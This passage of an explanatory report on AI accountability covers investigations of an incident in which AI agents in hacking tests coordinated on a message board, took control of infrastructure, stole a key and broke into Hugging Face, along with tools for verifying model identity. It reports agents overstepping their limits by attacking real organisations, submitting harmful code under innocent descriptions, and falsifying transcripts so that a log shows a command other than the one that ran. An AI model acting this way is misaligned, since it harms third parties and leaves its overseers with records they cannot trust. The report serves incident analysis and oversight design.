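To test for completeness, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. (Even if they had traced all 100, the lower 95% confidence limit on that share would be about 97%.) Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

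This check mattered because the first set of transcripts was much worse. OpenAI had supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can show how the attackers behaved, but not how many agents saw the board but did not take part. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the board at all.

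The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Some of the records that investigators had were false, because some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. Hash chains would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

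OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is more reassuring, and states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before they published theirs, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

The message board had a related weakness, because agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, since they saw no successful attempt and little reason for agents to make one, but they can't rule it out. Anyone logging an AI agent should send the log somewhere the agent cannot reach.

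### Too much to read

Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to nearly a billion words, or more than 30 years of full-time reading for one person. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted harmful code with an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

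The investigators would have done better to use a different model for at least some of the reading, because it would be less likely to have the same blind spots. They could then have compared the two models' summaries of the same transcripts and read the passages where the summaries differed.

### Alerts without a response

OpenAI had some of the evidence weeks before the attack. Its technical report gives this sequence:

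- On 12 May, an agent posted the first message on an earlier version of the board.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the shared software store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board.
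- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI made the connection by comparing records with Hugging Face. The login credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files included some that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in, and Hugging Face had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Because each company held part of the evidence, neither had to rely on the other's word.

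OpenAI believes its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI is judging in hindsight, and an alert helps only if people act on it. Staff let the test continue after the June alert, and hacking tests resumed within two days of the July alert. OpenAI now requires a pause after a serious alert unless staff quickly show the alert to be false. This rule addresses the June failure more directly than a better detector would.

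AISI had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI then found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. AISI traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the classifiers that block hacking, but its monitoring was not built to watch a run in progress. AISI believes no real-world harm resulted.

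Ten runs in 122 is 8%, with a usual 95% interval of about 5% to 14%. The true uncertainty is wider, because that interval assumes independent runs, and one agent had left public messages that other agents found and used. AISI could count the actions afterwards and attribute them to models, but it could not settle whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world. Its analysis gave a "mixed picture". That question matters for predicting what the agents would do next, and a log of actions alone isn't enough to answer it.

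The delay was even longer for an Australian Medicare portal that was accessed on 18 June 2026. The access was discovered in August, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Even a perfect record made on 18 June would have been useful only once someone read it.

### Who holds the record

OpenAI also controlled what the outside investigators could see. It set the dates they could examine, and the seven questions it agreed with them did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. It had shut down the research model behind about 95% of the participating agents, so nobody could rerun it. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit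 that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

OpenAI cooperated and supplied much more data than it had first offered. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla held the record and was also the defendant. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

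Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered evidence of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla found the file on its servers. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

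The traces on the car worked like one of Beshane's signed receipts, since they showed that a record existed and who should have it. The plaintiffs were lucky that the car's computer had survived. A claimant has no such device, because the department or its supplier holds every copy of her record. A hash filed with the national auditor would at least stop the department from denying that the record had existed.

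After the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies could decline to do this unless a law required it.

### Responsibility among several agents

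An accurate record of what each agent did may not show which of them was responsible. Suppose the department replaces its assistant with one agent that reads payslips, a second that applies the income rules, and a third that combines their results. The first misreads the claimant's income, and the second independently uses the wrong limit. Either mistake alone would have led to a refusal. If an investigator corrects only the first mistake, the claim is still refused, so the first agent seems blameless. The second seems blameless for the same reason.

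Du and Chen's system, also called Audita, is designed for such cases. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. After an accident, the system discards any action whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of remaining actions whose removal would have prevented the harm. An agent's degree of responsibility is

1/(*c* + *w*)

where *c* is the number of actions in the set and *w* is the number of other events that must be held as they were for the test to work. If several sets include the agent, it gets the highest value. In the example, preventing the refusal means removing both mistakes, so *c* is 2, *w* is 0, and each agent gets ½. If the refusal had needed both mistakes, removing either would have prevented it, and each agent would get 1. The degrees are therefore not shares of the blame and need not add up to one.

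Audita treats an omission, such as a checker's failure to stop a bad decision, in the same way as an action. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent contributed to the harm and broke a duty that the operator had declared in advance. The third agent, which correctly combined two wrong results, would be involved but not culpable.

The guarantees depend on three assumptions, and the Hugging Face incident would have strained all of them:

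- Investigators can rerun the system exactly. OpenAI had locked away the main model.
- Agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. The agents in July built their own channel, and some exchanged files elsewhere.
- Nobody steals a signing key. The agents stole one, though it protected access to the software store rather than the authorship of messages.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. They measured error as the total gap between the degrees of responsibility a method assigned and the true ones. A language model asked to name the agent at fault had an error of 0.589. Audita, which was not given the correct answers, had an error of 0.159. In 138 of 145 failures, the agent that had made the mistake shared responsibility with the agent whose duty was to combine the answers properly. By the same reasoning, a caseworker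 who approves a wrong flag will often share responsibility with the assistant.

The Audita software made no errors on a set of simulated robot accidents. The correct answers came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so this result shows that the software applies the theory correctly, but a court might not accept the theory. A more informative result is that Audita named nobody in 300 accidents that had no culprit, while language models named someone every time, even when "NONE" was an option.

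When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but still attributed no fault to innocent agents. However, changing only the agents' declared duties reversed its finding of fault in about 70% of cases, so an operator that writes the duties can largely decide in advance which agents will be found at fault.

Audita also lost its advantage on ordinary logs that nobody could rerun. On 184 such logs from an existing benchmark, it identified the right agent 41% of the time, while language models did so 41% to 51% of the time. All of the evidence comes from simulations or small experiments, and Du and Chen intend the results to inform human and legal judgement. For a benefits department that uses a hosted model and an ordinary log, Audita would currently add little to what a careful investigator can already do.

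## Showing that the tested, described and logged system is the same one

To repeat the decision on application 5172, an investigator needs the system that handled it on 3 March. Similarly, the department's records (the developer's test report, the register entry and the log) support one another only if they concern the same system. They may not, because a supplier can change a hosted model without telling its customers.

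### What can change between the records

| Part | A change to the benefits assistant | Earlier evidence it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier trains the model further | Almost any test of behaviour |
| System prompt (standing instructions sent with every request) | The department tells it to be stricter about missing payslips | Rates of flags and of mistaken flags |
| Tools | It gains access to the tax database | Tests of what harm it could do |
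| Safeguards | The supplier loosens a filter | Tests of the filter, but not capability tests run without it |
| Retrieval data | The department loads new income limits | Accuracy on the applications affected |
| Compression | The supplier stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 | Accuracy, especially on difficult cases |
| Provider | The department moves to another company that hosts the same model | Possibly all of it, since the new host may run the model differently |

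Storing weights in fewer bits, known as quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly alters its answers.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta's announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version". LMArena then said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes both statements. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

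On LMArena, the downloadable version of Maverick ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post quoted in Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. The original score was genuine but came from a different model. Meta had disclosed the difference in three words, without explaining what it had changed or how much the change mattered.

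Successive versions of a model can also share one name. AISI's April and May results for Mythos Preview came from two checkpoints, and only the later one completed Cooling Tower.

### Ways of checking identity

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version name or change notice | The provider's statement | A name and perhaps a date | The provider |
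| Hash of the weights | The weight files | A match or a mismatch | That the server runs the files someone hashed |
| Output comparison | Answers from a reference model and from the service | The strength of evidence that they differ | The reference, and that the provider treats test prompts like any others |
| Hardware attestation | The software and weights a server loads | A signed hash | The chip maker |
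| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights, a prompt, a reply and a proof | Valid or invalid | The cryptography and the checking software |

Asking a model what it is adds little evidence beyond the provider's own claim. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually named their family and developer, but gave reliable details about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. Models other than LLaMA generally identified themselves as LLaMA when a system prompt told them they were.

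Hashes work well when the checker has access to the weights. If the department runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can hash the files and compare the result with the hash in a test report. A match shows that the weights are identical, though the system prompt, tools and filters may still differ. A mismatch is less informative, because a harmless change of file format also changes the hash. A supplier that hosts a closed model can publish a hash, but the department can't tell whether the server loaded the matching file.

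### Comparing samples of answers

A customer who can't see a model's weights can compare its answers with those of a known copy, but checking whether individual answers match doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to local copies of the same models, with both set to always choose the most likely token. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

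Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared whole samples. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Choose 25 prompts. Collect ten answers to each from the published weights and ten from the commercial service.
2. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average this count over pairs from the published weights (*A*), pairs from the service (*B*) and mixed pairs (*M*). The score is *A* + *B* − 2*M*.
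4. Shuffle all the answers into two new groups and recalculate the score, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a score as high as the real one, conclude that the sources differ.

Suppose answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources agree at 9. The score is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources were the same model, the expected score would be zero.

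In simulations, the test detected compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) in a median of 77.4% of trials. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance would explain less than one of the 11. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.)

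A difference doesn't show what caused it. The provider may have compressed the model, or it may have implemented a setting such as randomness incorrectly. Cai and colleagues warn that even honest providers can look different because they use different software.

They also found that the test was easy to evade. When 20% of a provider's answers came from a compressed copy, the test detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed copy. Text classifiers did no better than guessing. A provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send those to the genuine model.

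Detection fails at 20% because the expected score is multiplied by *s*² when a share *s* of the answers comes from another model, so a score of 6 falls to 0.24. Detecting the mixture would take roughly 25 times as many answers. An audit that cost $1 would then cost about $25, which is still cheap, but the larger sample would also pick up more of the harmless differences between honest providers.

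*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a newer test and tries it on cases where the model has been compressed, trained further or replaced entirely. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token is even more sensitive, but many providers don't reveal those probabilities, and the checker needs a trusted copy of the model.

The benefits department has no such copy of a closed model. During its trial, it could save a sample of the model's answers to invented applications that look like ordinary traffic, then compare new samples with the saved one every month. This would help detect changes since the trial, but it would not show whether the trial used the model described in the developer's system card. With 12 independent monthly tests, a 5% false-alarm rate per test would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years, and a 1% rate would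 do so in 11%.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run software in a sealed area that the server's operator can't alter unnoticed. The processor hashes what it loads there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

Attestation slows a busy server only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without the protection. The protection reduced output by 15% when the server handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service operates.

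The customer still needs to know which hash to expect. If AISI put the hash of the model it tested in its report, the department could check the supplier's server against it. The attestation would cover only what the processor hashed, so it might leave out a system prompt or retrieved document that arrives with each request. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that the attestation depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on the hardware's resistance to attacks that extract its secrets.

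### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each reply, it supplies a proof that the committed model produces that reply from the given prompt. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without having to trust the provider or a chip maker.

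Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system for open-weight models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives measurements for an older system, zkLLM.

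| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

The hardware and the exact claims differ, so the table shows only what is possible. FlashProve still needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server takes to process the same text. That would be too expensive for a large chatbot company, but perhaps not for the benefits department. At Sable's estimated 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, generating proofs for 400,000 applications of that length a year would cost about $26,000.

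FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and doesn't hide the model's architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Its main benchmark checked only one generated token per request (Ticong, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, 2026). Sable checks the whole reply and handles up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and plans to add zero-knowledge layers.

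A more basic difficulty is that both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version. Evaluators would also have to test that version, because otherwise a valid proof would tie the reply to an untested model.

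Song's system avoids this by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation within a tolerance. The tradeoff is that a provider can skip almost half the computation under the default settings and still pass. The system is also at an early stage, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

None of these three systems can show that the department loaded the right income limits or gave the assistant an accurate copy of the payslip.

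### When a change should void a test

Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful. A test result should still count after a change that could not plausibly make the tested claim false. If the supplier tightens a filter, for example, the model underneath can still do whatever it did in a capability test with the filter off. But the department should repeat its trial, because the tighter filter might block honest applications that mention drugs or violence.

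Further training on one task can change a model's answers on another, so a supplier's assurance that an update "only affects coding" is a poor reason to skip a fairness test. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on computer code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, their test could detect the change in its answers more than half the time, though the change may not have made the answers worse.

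The department could rerun 1,000 past applications after each update. If the new version changes 12 flags, that is 1.2%, or about 4,800 people a year (95% interval roughly 2,800 to 8,300). The department should also run the old version twice, because random variation alone will change some flags.

Developers' safety frameworks have their own retest rules, which concern severe harm:

| Rule | What leads to a new assessment | Who applies it first |
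|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A new frontier model, or a significant change to an existing model's release | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy | A Risk Report is due every three to six months | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A schedule that should catch a model before it reaches a dangerous level | Google DeepMind |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" | The system's provider |

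A rule that requires reassessment after significant changes can miss the combined effect of several small ones. Reassessment on a fixed schedule will eventually pick this up, but until then a customer may be relying on an assessment that is several months old.

The AI Act requires providers to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial. This exception is sensible for routine updates, but it rewards providers for describing their planned changes broadly.

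The two kinds of rule can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant's model with a cheaper one that is no better at hacking or weapons design. The developer may have no reason to repeat its tests for severe harm, but the new model could flag different people, so the department may have made a substantial modification. If the supplier instead published the old model's weights, OpenAI's rule would call for a new assessment even though nothing in the benefits office had changed.

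### Putting the links in a safety case

A safety case sets out a main claim, the smaller claims it depends on and the evidence for each. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Suppose the department claims that the assistant it uses today wrongly flags UK nationals and other applicants at rates within one percentage point of each other:

| What has to be true | Evidence | Weakness |
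|---|---|---|
| The tested version met this standard | A trial on past applications | The trial included few non-UK nationals |
| The department still uses that version | The supplier's change notices | The supplier could be wrong or dishonest |
| Current applications resemble those in the trial | A sample from the log | The sample predates a change in the benefit rules |
| Caseworkers handle flags as they did in the trial | Records of overruled flags | Nobody has compared them with the trial |

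Each document might look sound when read alone. The table shows that the argument depends on the supplier's word in the second row, so the department can decide whether to pay for attestation or run monthly comparisons.

The objection to safety cases is that a tidy argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 66%. If the second claim has only a 50% chance, the chance that all four are true falls to 36%, but the table would look much the same.

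People writing a safety case may also assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the work largely as paperwork and missed serious hazards.

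One defence is a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. *Safety Cases* suggests that regulators consider one alongside the safety case. For the benefits assistant, whoever writes the risk case might start by asking the supplier for a list of every change since the trial, then rerun the trial's applications and check whether any flags had changed.
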